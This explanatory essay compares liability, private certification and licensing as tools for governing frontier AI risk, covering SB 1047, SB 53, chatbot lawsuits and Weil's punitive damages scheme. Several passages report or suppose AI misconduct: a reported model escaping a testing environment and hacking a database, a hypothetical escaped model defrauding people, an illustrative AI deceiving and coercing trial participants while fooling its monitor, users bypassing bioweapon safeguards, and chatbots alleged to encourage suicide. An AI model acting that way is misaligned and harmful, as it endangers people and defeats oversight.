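# Liability, private certification and licensing as ways to govern frontier AI risk

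## What are the three tools, and how do they differ?

Liability, private certification and licensing are three ways a state can reduce the risk that a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, contributes to a catastrophe. Liability lets people who suffer harm sue the company responsible. Under private certification, state-approved private bodies check AI developers, and some proposals would shield developers from lawsuits if they pass. Licensing requires a company to get a government agency's permission before it builds or releases a model. Since 2023, much of the American debate over the gravest AI risks has been about which of these tools to use and how to combine them.

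*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) loosely defines frontier systems as those with capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge." A statute needs a more exact threshold that a company can check for itself, and California set one at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks such thresholds become outdated. Many earlier ones would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were clearly at the frontier but owed much of their ability to training after the main run. Ball would regulate the company that builds frontier models (the frontier developer) rather than individual models.

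### One failure under each tool

Suppose a company releases a model with safeguards meant to stop it from helping anyone make a biological weapon. A user bypasses them, gets expert-level help from the model, and releases a pathogen that kills 2,000 people and causes $10 billion of harm.

Under liability alone, no official looks at the model before release. The company has a reason to spend money on safeguards because a court might later make it pay for harm. After the attack, the victims' families sue in tort. Private lawsuits like theirs enforce tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed. Its two main forms are negligence, under which the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, under which it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially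 dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell sets out the standard model of how these rules change behaviour. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The best level of care is the x that minimises x + p(x)h, the total expected cost to society. Suppose the chance of the $10 billion disaster is 1% with no extra safeguards, 0.5% with a $20 million package and 0.4% with a $100 million package. The total expected costs are then $100 million, $70 million and $140 million, so the $20 million package is the best level of care.

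Both rules lead the company to choose that package. Under strict liability, the company bears the whole sum, so it minimises the same sum society would want minimised. Under negligence, assuming the court correctly sets the standard at $20 million, the company owes nothing if it spends that much but faces the full expected damages if it spends less.

Strict liability and negligence can lead to different decisions about whether to release a model at all. Under negligence, a careful company pays $20 million per release, while the expected cost to society is $70 million. The company would therefore go ahead with a release worth $40 million under negligence, but not under strict liability. A court applying strict liability has to establish the harm and who caused it. Under negligence, it must also work out how much care was reasonable and how much the company took. The negligence standard can't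 cover anything the court can't observe, such as how hard the company's own testers tried to break the safeguards, so the company has less reason to do that work well.

With private certification, a private body makes part of this judgment before the attack. In Ball's voluntary version, developers ask such a body to confirm that they meet a heightened standard of care. Government authorises and oversees these bodies, and can authorise several so that they compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. A certifier might check how well the safeguards resist attempts to get around them and whether the developer monitors use for illicit requests, both of which would matter in the pathogen case.

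The developer's liability after the attack depends on the legal reward for certification. A safe harbor shields a company from certain claims if it meets stated conditions. Ball's safe harbor covers tort claims over misuse by users, which the families' claims would be, so a certified developer that kept to the conditions would owe them nothing on those claims. A rebuttable presumption is weaker. The court assumes that the company took reasonable care unless the victims prove otherwise. Victims suing for negligence have to prove carelessness anyway, so how much a presumption helps the company depends largely on how much evidence the statute requires to overcome it. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was an attempt to put state-approved private certification into law.

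Under licensing, a developer needs an agency's permission before it can release a model. The agency examines the model or the developer's evidence about it, then grants permission, refuses it or attaches conditions. If the agency's testers find the way around the safeguards, the company must fix the problem before release, and the attack does not happen by this route. If they miss it, the model is released with official approval. The agency can later suspend the licence, but that does not compensate the families, who must still rely on tort law unless the licensing statute provides another remedy. The federal government's review of new models in 2026 had some of these features, though it was not called licensing.

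| | Tort liability | Private certification | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Courts, case by case | Private bodies, within terms the state approves | A government agency, under a statute |
| When it applies | After harm, though the threat of a suit works earlier | Before harm and at intervals; any legal protection matters afterwards | Before building or release |
| What the decision-maker must know | Harm and cause; for negligence, also what care was reasonable and what care the company took | Whether the developer meets the standard; the state must also judge the certifier | Whether the model is safe enough to release |
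| Who pays | The developer and its insurers, as far as their money goes; victims bear the rest | The developer pays for checks; victims bear any harm that a safe harbor covers | The developer pays to comply, and taxpayers or fees fund the agency |
| How it fails | The harm exceeds what the company can pay, or nobody can prove the cause | Certifiers go easy on the firms that choose them | The agency misses a danger, holds back a safe model, or bends to organised interests |

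### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's working paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identifies four factors in choosing between liability after harm and rules set beforehand: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Liability is favoured when private parties know more, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the people who understand the risk. If injurers couldn't pay or might escape suit, that favours regulation, because the threat of liability gives them less reason to take care.

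A frontier developer knows more about its systems than an agency does, because it has run the tests, seen the failures and kept most of the results to itself. But Ball points out that researchers don't fully understand how these systems work or how to control them, so even the developer may know too little. An agency might also know things about hostile states or terrorist groups that no company does.

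The largest developers could probably pay for $1 billion of harm, but a pandemic could cost more than any company is worth. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Once the damages exceed what a company can pay, further harm does not increase the amount it stands to lose.

Whether a developer can escape a lawsuit depends on the evidence. The pathogen case is easy to prove if investigators find the user's conversations with the model, but hard if the user also had textbooks, other models and an accomplice with laboratory training. California legislators recognized this problem in 2024, when they drafted a requirement that developers take reasonable care to ensure that a model's actions, and the resulting harm, could be traced back to it.

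Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation by an agency, because courts act only when something has gone wrong, while an agency has to examine safe and unsafe firms alike. This advantage is somewhat smaller for frontier AI, because an agency would have to watch only the few firms that build such models.

Shavell thought societies had, on the whole, sorted these cases sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), showed that neither tool alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little and injurers sometimes escape suit or can't pay in full. Using both together is generally better. Shavell's scheme has no separate category for private certification. The case for certification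 rests on the first factor, with the idea that specialist private bodies can learn more than an agency and judge better than a court. Where certification comes with a safe harbor, the public gives up some liability in exchange for this possible advantage.

### From licensing proposals to disclosure laws

Licensing was prominent early in the debate. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. In July the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, by researchers from companies, universities and research institutes, discussed licences for frontier models. Narayanan and colleagues count it among the proposals that shaped the public debate. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with an independent body to issue licences, but Congress enacted none of these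 proposals.

California took a different approach with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws and bills, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training began a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

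SB 1047 belongs with liability rather than licensing because, even under that last rule, the developer would have judged the risk itself and answered for the judgment later, without an official approving the model. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the state Attorney General could have held developers liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the penalties: up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first offence and up to 30% for a repeat, with damages available on top. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, that means up to $10 million and then up to $30 million. The bill also borrowed from the other tools by requiring yearly independent audits and creating a state Board of Frontier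 Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mostly to the bill's scope. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not argue against liability itself, and he called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

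Newsom then commissioned an expert working group, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a much narrower bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. It became law on September 29, 2025. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) puts most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on these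 risks when they report dangers.

The bill had been stronger a few months earlier. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. By September the audits had been removed and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, changes the committee attributed to opposition concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, wrote that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law and that it traded away safety and liability provisions. Even so, the approach has spread to New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists alongside California as states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI.

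A disclosure law like SB 53 would have been quite useful in the pathogen case. Outsiders could have read the company's account of its safeguards before the attack, and an employee who thought it false could have gone to the Attorney General. But SB 53 sets no standard for the safeguards. A developer must describe how it approaches using third parties to test for catastrophic risk, but it need not hire any. No official could have stopped the release. If the company had published a weak framework, followed it and reported the attack on time, it would not have violated the statute. If it had ignored its framework, the Attorney General could have sought up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

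The families would not have received anything under SB 53 either. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the law imposes no downstream liability on developers. The law also leaves existing legal remedies unchanged, so the families' claim for compensation would rest on ordinary tort law.

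## When can a frontier developer be sued for harm its AI causes?

A victim who sues a developer for negligence must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind for which courts award damages. These rules apply to AI developers without any new statute.

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, found that a developer that neglects industry-leading safety practices may greatly increase its risk of being held liable. It also found that courts in different states may treat misuse by third parties very differently. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, concludes that ordinary negligence is the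 only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

Two stricter rules might also apply. Product liability holds sellers responsible for defective products, and parts of it apply no matter how careful the seller was. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and some scholars want them to include advanced AI among these activities. How much these rules would matter depends on who was harmed and how.

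### Harm to the user

Many early lawsuits concern people who came to harm after long conversations with a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead, including the negligence claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words, but the judge said she was not prepared to hold that they were speech at that stage.

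At this point in a lawsuit, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would make a valid claim. Garcia won the right to continue, but no court decided whether the app was defective or had caused her son's death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and four related ones.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and helped him plan it. OpenAI denies responsibility and says their son misused the product. Duty is the easiest element for the parents to establish, because a company that offers something to the public generally has to take care not to expose users to foreseeable physical injury. To prove breach, they need evidence of what OpenAI did or failed to do, such as rushing its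 safety tests or ignoring signs of distress in the conversations. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs in cases this egregious will probably find enough evidence to reach a jury. But the cost of finding it lowers what they can get in a settlement and may stop some of them from suing. He would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when the same behaviour by a person would be a crime or an intentional wrong.

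Causation is harder to prove, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, though with exceptions. The parents also have to show that their son would probably have lived if OpenAI had taken proper care. Damages are straightforward when someone has died, but much less so when the injury is only emotional. Suppose a careless developer's chatbot draws a child into sexual conversations that cause severe distress. Ramakrishnan thinks current negligence law would give the child no remedy, because the duty of care covers emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

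Product liability would help the parents mainly with breach. They could argue that ChatGPT was less safe than consumers reasonably expect, without proving what OpenAI's engineers should have done differently, but they would still have to prove causation. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is a poor fit, since courts rarely apply it to something that much of the public does every day.

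State governments, as well as families, are now suing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A claim that a company misled the public does not usually require proof that a particular conversation caused a particular death, which is the hardest step for families, so the states may be able to avoid it. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents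 plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. All of these October complaints are allegations. The harms they describe are far smaller in scale than a catastrophe, and in the private suits the victim is known, the chat records exist, and OpenAI could pay damages.

### Misuse against a third party

A lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people, comes somewhat closer to the pathogen case. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiffs in *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, from December 2025, similarly allege that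 ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her.

OpenAI's arguments in the Florida case concern duty and causation. People generally have no duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime, and a deliberate crime can break the causal link between someone else's earlier carelessness and the harm. Courts make exceptions when the defendant's own conduct made a foreseeable crime more likely, as when someone hands a weapon to an obviously dangerous person.

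Foreseeability would probably be easier to show in the pathogen case than in the Florida one. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI itself reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A company that has published such a finding can't easily argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable.

Even so, the families in the pathogen case could prove that the developer was careless and still lose on causation. Suppose the developer had skipped the $20 million safeguards package, which would have cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The package would have prevented half of such attacks, but courts require a plaintiff to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. The families would need more specific evidence, such as records showing that the missing safeguard would have blocked this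 attacker's method. The standard economic model of negligence omits this problem, so it overstates the liability a careless developer faces. Under strict liability, the families would only have to connect the attack to the model, without showing that any particular safeguard would have stopped it.

Product liability might not help plaintiffs much, because they would have to show a defect, and a model that gives expert help with biology may be working as its developer intended. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it can apply to a developer that carelessly gives the wrong people access to a dangerous model, even if the model has no defect.

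His main argument against strict liability for misuse is that it makes the developer pay for harm to others without crediting it for benefits to others. Strict liability would stop the release described earlier, which was worth $40 million to the developer but had an expected cost to society of $70 million. If other people would gain $60 million from the model, stopping the release would be a mistake, and negligence would let it go ahead. The argument is good for ordinary releases, but it depends on courts setting the standard of care correctly. If the outside benefits are small, negligence allows releases that do more harm than good.

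### Harm by a system acting on its own

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked another company's online database. Ramakrishnan describes this as the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from internal use at a frontier company and causing trouble outside it. Product liability is of little use here because the developer has not sold the model. Negligence covers careless testing and internal use, but it mostly protects people from physical harm.

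At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley said an AI agent might crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank so that people can't get their money, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Patients who were physically injured could sue a careless developer under ordinary negligence law. The bank's customers might have no claim, because negligence law rarely imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. They also couldn't sue the model, because it is not a legal person. Ramakrishnan would fill this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things the law would treat as crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

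Ball opposes holding developers liable in tort when customers misuse their systems, but he accepts liability when the systems act on their own. His example in 2025 was an OpenAI model that escapes during testing and starts defrauding people online. He thought few would dispute that OpenAI should be liable. If Ramakrishnan is right about financial loss, however, the victims might have no negligence claim under current law.

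A 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In Congress, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Before its introduction, Hawley said his bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so such a bill would add little for injured patients, but it could help people who lost only money a good deal if it gave them a right to sue. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability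 proposal*.

The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the same hearing that state tort law could already support civil claims over AI agents, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. The case for strict liability is strongest for powerful systems that their makers can't reliably control. Courts reserve the rule for activities that stay dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and running such a system arguably meets that test.

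| | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for abnormal danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the user | The victim must prove careless design, testing or warnings; courts rarely compensate purely emotional harm | The victim must prove a defect, and the court must accept that the AI system is a product | Poor fit, because chatbot use is so common |
| Misuse against a third party | The victim must also show that proper care would probably have prevented the crime | Hard to use if the model worked as designed | The victim need not identify a missing safeguard, but courts would have to extend the rule to AI |
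| System acting on its own | Covers internal use, but rarely purely financial loss | Little use if the developer never sold or distributed the model | Best fit, though still an extension of current law |

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. It would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such under federal law. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and that he saw no reason to treat AI differently.

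According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the Act would let victims sue a developer that designed its system carelessly, failed to warn them properly, broke an explicit promise or sold a dangerous product. Victims would still have to prove causation, but a violation of a safety law would count as a defect, and in some incidents a jury could infer a defect from what happened. State attorneys general and the US Attorney General could also sue, subject to a four-year limit. The National Law Review noted that the Act would cover harm from before its enactment if the victim sued afterwards, and suggested this might be unfair to defendants. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the Act would displace state law only where the two conflict.

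The Act would help users and their families most. It would help victims of misuse less, because it limits strict liability when a deployer (a business that uses or resells the model) has made a major unauthorized change. A developer might therefore avoid strict liability if a deployer had removed the safeguards. Victims of a model that escaped during testing would also find it hard to claim that the developer had sold a dangerous product.

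Senators Peter Welch and Angus King became cosponsors in March 2026, but the bill had not become law by early August, when Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted. The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of the common law, may offer courts guidance sooner. After it endorsed strict product liability in its 1964 summary, most states adopted the rule within a few years. Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University are now drafting the institute's project on civil liability for AI, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

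### Weil's case for liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks liability should be the central tool for governing AI risk. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he warns that abandoning it could leave "a dangerous regulatory vacuum". He starts from the fact that a developer collects the profits from a risky model while other people bear much of the risk. Customers can refuse to buy a product that endangers them, but people who would die in an AI-enabled pandemic have no such influence over the developer.

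A developer that has to pay for the harm its AI causes has a reason to look for whatever precautions work best, and no regulator has to know in advance what they are. Weil favours strict liability because negligence rewards only the precautions that a court can identify and check. Under strict liability, a developer also gains from inventing a new safeguard, delaying a release or deciding not to build a model at all. For harms too large for any company to pay for, he would add punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

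Weil also argues that liability can work while people disagree about how dangerous AI is. An agency has to settle on some view of the risk before it can write a rule. Under liability, a company that believes its models are safe should expect to pay very little, so it has less reason to object, which is politically useful. But an overconfident company will take too little care because it doesn't expect to be sued, and liability corrects that mistake only after someone has suffered harm. That is tolerable for the harms in the current lawsuits, where companies can learn from early cases, but not for harm on the scale of a pandemic.

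### Ball's objections

Ball accepts that tort law should govern many uses of AI. He objects to applying it to the development of frontier models, and above all to holding developers liable for what their customers do with them. Weil's essay responds to Kevin Frazier's *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, not to Ball, so this section infers some of its replies to Ball from Weil's general argument.

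Ball argues that AI is becoming a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. If someone uses a phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He thinks that holding the provider of such a basic technology liable for its misuse would be like holding it liable for the harms of civilization. But Ball also says that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Legislators limited their liability while controlling them in other ways, and frontier AI has few comparable controls. This lack of controls worries Weil, and Ball proposes private certification to address it. The comparison is also weaker where a developer can recognise a dangerous request and refuse it, since a power company doesn't know what its customers use electricity for.

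Courts limit liability to harms that a company could reasonably have foreseen, but Ball argues that intelligence is involved in almost everything people do, so almost any harm might count. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything that anyone then does with that intelligence. Under negligence, the seller would usually owe nothing, because the victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that the seller had failed to take. The story is a more serious problem for strict liability. The usual reply is that strict liability covers only the kind of danger that makes an activity abnormal, so a court could make a developer pay for an engineered pandemic without making it pay for every dishonest email that its model helped someone write. It isn't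 obvious where courts would draw that line.

Another objection is that plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its share of the blame. Courts can often divide responsibility among defendants, but in some states a company only partly at fault may have to pay the full damages. For catastrophic risk, though, there is a case for holding the developer liable. It may be the only company involved that can both prevent the harm and pay for a substantial part of it, and a startup without assets has little to fear from a lawsuit.

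Ball also worries that juries without technical knowledge would write the first real safety standards for AI, in whichever cases happened to reach them. He thinks a single bad ruling could set American companies back by months in their competition with China. He expects few useful precedents, since most tort suits end in dismissal or settlement, and the settlement in *Garcia* supports him here. Weil would reply that strict liability requires no standard of care, because the jury decides only what harm occurred and what caused it. This answers Ball's complaint about standards, but juries would still have to decide difficult questions of causation and the size of the award. Ball's whole objection would still apply if courts keep to negligence, as Ramakrishnan wants.

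Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, usually can't monitor how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards. Ball argues that any liability rule would amount to near-strict liability for these developers, because a plaintiff could always say that a closed model would have been safer. On Weil's principle, a company that gives up control of a dangerous model should pay for the resulting harm, so near-strict liability would be the right result. But developers who give models away capture little of their value, so strict liability would discourage even releases that do far more good than harm. A jury in a negligence case could take a release's benefits into account, so Ball's conclusion does not follow for negligence unless juries ignore them.

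Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. The federal programme for vaccine injuries delivers about 85%. This is a strong objection to tort law as a way to compensate people, but a weaker one to Weil's case, which is mainly about deterrence. A developer that has to pay $1 billion has the same reason to be careful whether the victims receive $500 million or $850 million. The legal costs are still a waste, and they discourage people with smaller claims from suing.

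Weil's argument depends on developers looking for dangers that outsiders can't see. Ramakrishnan raises a harder problem for Weil, which is that the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason not to look too hard or publish what they find. OpenAI's report on biological threats could become evidence against it, while a company that never ran the tests would leave plaintiffs with less to use. So although Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best form of liability, he thinks relying on it alone would be "in certain respects perverse". He wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce these risks before anyone is harmed.

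## Can liability deter a disaster too large for any company to pay for?

Liability can lose most of its deterrent effect when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a $100 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer is worth $50 billion, and courts hold it strictly liable for all the harm.

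| | Chance | Harm | Expected harm | What the firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1% | $100 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | | | $11 million | $1.5 million |

The firm expects to pay about 14% of the harm it expects to cause. A $3 million safeguard that halved the chance of the catastrophe would benefit society by $5 million but save the firm only $250,000, so a firm that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it. A firm ten times richer would save $2.5 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

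A pandemic could easily cause a trillion dollars of damage. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The same article proposes making all frontier companies jointly liable for whatever the responsible firm can't pay, much as state guaranty associations make insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor. Each company would then have a reason to monitor the others. But five firms worth $50 billion each could together pay only a quarter of a trillion-dollar loss, and the firm that caused the catastrophe would lose no more than it would without joint liability.

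Strict liability alone doesn't solve the problem either. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), published in July, presents a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would help victims a lot if the developer could afford the damages. But the institute's summary lists no insurance requirement, so the developer in the example would still expect to pay only $500,000 for the catastrophe.

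Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can deter better than strict liability when a firm could become insolvent, because a careful firm may owe nothing. In his example, a firm worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A $10 million safety programme would leave a 1% chance of catastrophe, a $50 million programme 0.5%, and a $200 million programme 0.1%. Society does best with the $200 million programme. Under strict liability, the firm can pay at most $5 billion in damages, so its total expected costs are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, and it chooses the $10 million programme. Under negligence, if a court would accept the $50 million programme as reasonable care, the firm would choose that one, because it would owe no damages and its total cost would be $50 million.

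This advantage is real but limited. In the same example, if the court required the $200 million programme, the firm would do better to spend $10 million and risk losing everything. Its expected damages under the cheapest programme are only $50 million, so no liability rule that applies only after a catastrophe can give it a financial reason to spend another $190 million on safety.

### Punitive damages for near misses

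In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024), Weil proposes making the firm pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award punitive damages after a near miss, meaning an accident that the firm can pay for but that could easily have been far worse. Punitive damages are added to compensation, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct.

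In the example, the court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after the $100 million accident. A 1% chance of paying $1 billion costs the firm $10 million in expectation, which brings its total expected cost to the full $11 million. (An award of $950 million would be enough if we count the $500,000 that the firm already expects to lose from the catastrophe itself.) The firm would now buy the $3 million safeguard, provided the court would recognise the lower risk and reduce the award.

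Weil's essay *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and it fools the weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages.

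The award in this illustration is probably too small. If the trial had a 10% chance of going wrong in this way, the firm would have expected to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk. Applying the same shortcut to the release in the first example would produce an award of $10 million instead of $1 billion, and add $100,000 to what the firm expects to pay.

Weil's general formula avoids this error. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024), a plaintiff's punitive award is

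S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. In the first example, N is $10 million, CP is $100 million for all the victims together, and CT is $1 million, so the award is $1 billion if the last fraction equals one. But when Weil discusses how a jury would estimate CT, he treats it as the harm the system actually did, which reintroduces the error. To apply the formula correctly, a jury would have to estimate how likely the accident was as well as how likely the catastrophe was.

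The last fraction reflects Weil's main condition, that precautions against the small harm must also reduce the large one. E stands for elasticity. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. EP is the elasticity for this plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average across all compensable harms.

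In the drug trial, the developer could have screened every message to participants, which would have prevented the lawsuit but left the system just as deceptive. Or it could have fixed the training that made the system deceptive, which would have reduced the risk of both a lawsuit and a catastrophe. The scheme works only if the threat of damages leads developers to fix the underlying problem. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine, the error may be very weak evidence of catastrophic risk, and an injury like that should carry a much smaller punitive award.

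Dividing by CT also gives some protection against cosmetic fixes. If the firm in the first example halved the chance of the accident without reducing the risk of the catastrophe, the award would double to $2 billion and the firm would still expect to pay $10 million in punitive damages. The protection fails if the chance of the accident falls below about 1 in 5,000, because the correct award would then exceed $50 billion, more than the firm could pay. It also fails if the accident can no longer happen, because there would be no award.

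### Trout's objections and Weil's answers

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout raises four objections to Weil's scheme: it lacks legal precedent and may be unconstitutional, suitable near misses may be hard to find, courts will estimate the risks badly, and the threat of an award will do little to make firms more careful. Weil's published replies are mostly to other critics, but they address many of the same issues.

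The constitutional problem is the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. An extra $1 billion after a $100 million accident is a ratio of 10 to 1, so a 9-to-1 limit would remove only a tenth of the deterrent. In Weil's drug trial, however, the ratio is 200 to 1. If the accident in the first example had done $10 million of harm, the limit would allow $90 million in punitive damages instead of $1 billion. The limit therefore weakens the scheme most when a dangerous failure happens to do little harm.

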